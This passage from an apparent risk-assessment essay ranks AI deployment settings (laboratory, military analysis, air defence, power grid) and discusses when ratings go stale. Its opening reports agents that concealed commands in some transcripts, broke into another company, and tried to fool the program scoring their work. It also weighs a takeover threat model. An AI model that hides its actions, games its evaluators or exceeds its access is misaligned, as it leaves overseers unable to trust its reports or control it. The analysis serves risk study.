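The laboratory is the only one of the six settings where a failure can change the systems in the other five. The same company may supply both the model that reads intelligence and the one that helps a grid's dispatchers, and a fault from its laboratory would reach both settings. The incident also showed that agents may conceal what they do. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

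Cotra can rank the laboratory first without weights that favour correlation and detection. If a takeover is credible, the laboratory's severity is very high, and if the agents themselves work to prolong the failure, so is its adversarial pressure. The laboratory would then be the only setting rated very high on all four merged criteria, so it would come first under any weights. The four-level scale even understates the gap, because it puts a takeover in the same class as a long blackout.

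Steckler replies that several unlikely events would have to follow one another. Suppose the hidden deployment exists and each of the six steps has a 40% chance once the previous ones have happened. The chance of a takeover is then 0.4⁶, or 0.4%. At 80% a step, it is 26%. An assessor who ignores outcomes rarer than one in 100 failures would drop the takeover in the first case and keep it in the second. Nobody has the data to choose between 40% and 80%. Some steps may also be much more likely than others, since companies are already handing work to agents.

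The agents' motives are another weak point in Cotra's case. Cotra found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the program that would score their work, so that they could fool it. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that today's models fail in ways related to their assigned task and do not scheme against people. On that reading, the agents were cheating on a test and had no plans beyond it. Cotra answers that they could easily have deceived human investigators if they had tried, but this claim about ability leaves open whether future agents will be motivated to.

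The step about dependence also has evidence on both sides. In an earlier Planned Obsolescence essay, *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra warns that armed forces could come to rely wholly on one AI company. The Pentagon's move from one supplier to eight is evidence against this. But Cotra also expects AI systems from different developers to go through similar training, so the eight suppliers' systems might share the same hidden fault.

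### The case for putting infrastructure first

A third view, close to that of the Carnegie paper by Pendleton and colleagues, starts from how much else depends on electricity. Hospitals, water pumps, telephones and data centres all stop working without power. The worst credible outcome could happen without a war or a scheming AI, since the weather brought Texas within minutes of it.

The grid ranks above air defence only if severity gets more weight than speed and timely correction combined. An assessor concerned mainly with how many people a failure could harm might well choose such weights.

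The main objection is that grid failures are the easiest to notice and among the easiest to repair. Spain and Portugal had nearly all their power back by the morning after their blackout. Everyone affected noticed it at once, whereas OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had broken into another company. The objection is weaker if the grid company dismisses its dispatchers, because the grid's rating for timely correction would then be high instead of moderate. Under the weights for speed and lethal harm, the grid would then overtake air defence if severity's weight rose only slightly above that of speed.

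### Three ways to get the ranking wrong

An assessor who rates "the military" instead of a particular use will probably take the worst rating from each military system. The speed rating would come from the air defence battery, and the ratings for severity and timely correction from the analysis model. The combined row scores very high on four criteria and high on breadth, for a total of 19 out of 20, while no actual setting in the table scores more than 17. It dominates air defence and the power grid, but it describes a system that nobody operates. An assessor can spot the error when the reasons in one row refer to different machines. The same error can also make a rating too low, because the military also uses the archive scanner.

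The mistake of counting a safeguard that exists only in policy is harder to spot. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. An assessor who relies on the policy will rate such a weapon as though it stopped after every attack, but a commander under pressure could lift that restriction with one order.

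Defense One reports that US policy requires people to select every target. If a careful check takes half an hour, 1,000 targets in a day need 500 hours of work, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts. At the 5,000 targets a day that Kane and Chaudhry cite from a book about Maven, the checks would need 313 people. These figures are an upper bound, because planners can check many targets before a war begins. But if an assessor assumes that the checks happen and lowers the analysis model's rating for timely correction from very high to moderate, the model falls from second place to fourth on the weights for correlation and detection. An assessor can test a safeguard by looking for a record of the last time it stopped something.

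Ratings also go out of date when a system gets new permissions. Suppose the military lets the analysis model send its target list straight to a missile launcher. The model, the data and the staff stay the same, but the speed rating rises from moderate to very high. The setting now scores 3.55 to 3.90 on the weights for speed and lethal harm and replaces air defence in first place. Nobody will notice the change if the assessment still describes "a tool that supports analysts". A rating is suspect whenever it is older than the system's current list of permissions.

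### When to rate a setting again

Several changes should prompt a new rating, and most of them are under way in the US military:

- New permissions. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, reports that the Air Force's plans for agents will need new doctrine, training and permissions.
- A new model in the same role. After a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon cancelled the company's contract and turned to OpenAI, according to Desmarais, in *AI on the battlefield*. Attack success rates and shared faults can differ sharply between models.
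- A higher level of autonomy. National Defense University's *Losing the Loop* sets out levels of military autonomy. At the fourth, a system selects and acts by itself within defined missions, and people exercise their authority earlier, when they design and authorise it.
- Faster approval. A November memo aims to shorten the Pentagon's process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports. Less time for approval may mean fewer tests behind a rating.
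- A new organisation in charge. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes deadlines for setting up a command that did not exist when anyone rated the older systems. A new command changes who hears a warning and who can act on it.

A fixed review date is a useful backstop, but it can't replace these triggers. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. Under the 30-day rule in the Pentagon's AI strategy, a setting rated once a year could change models several times between reviews.
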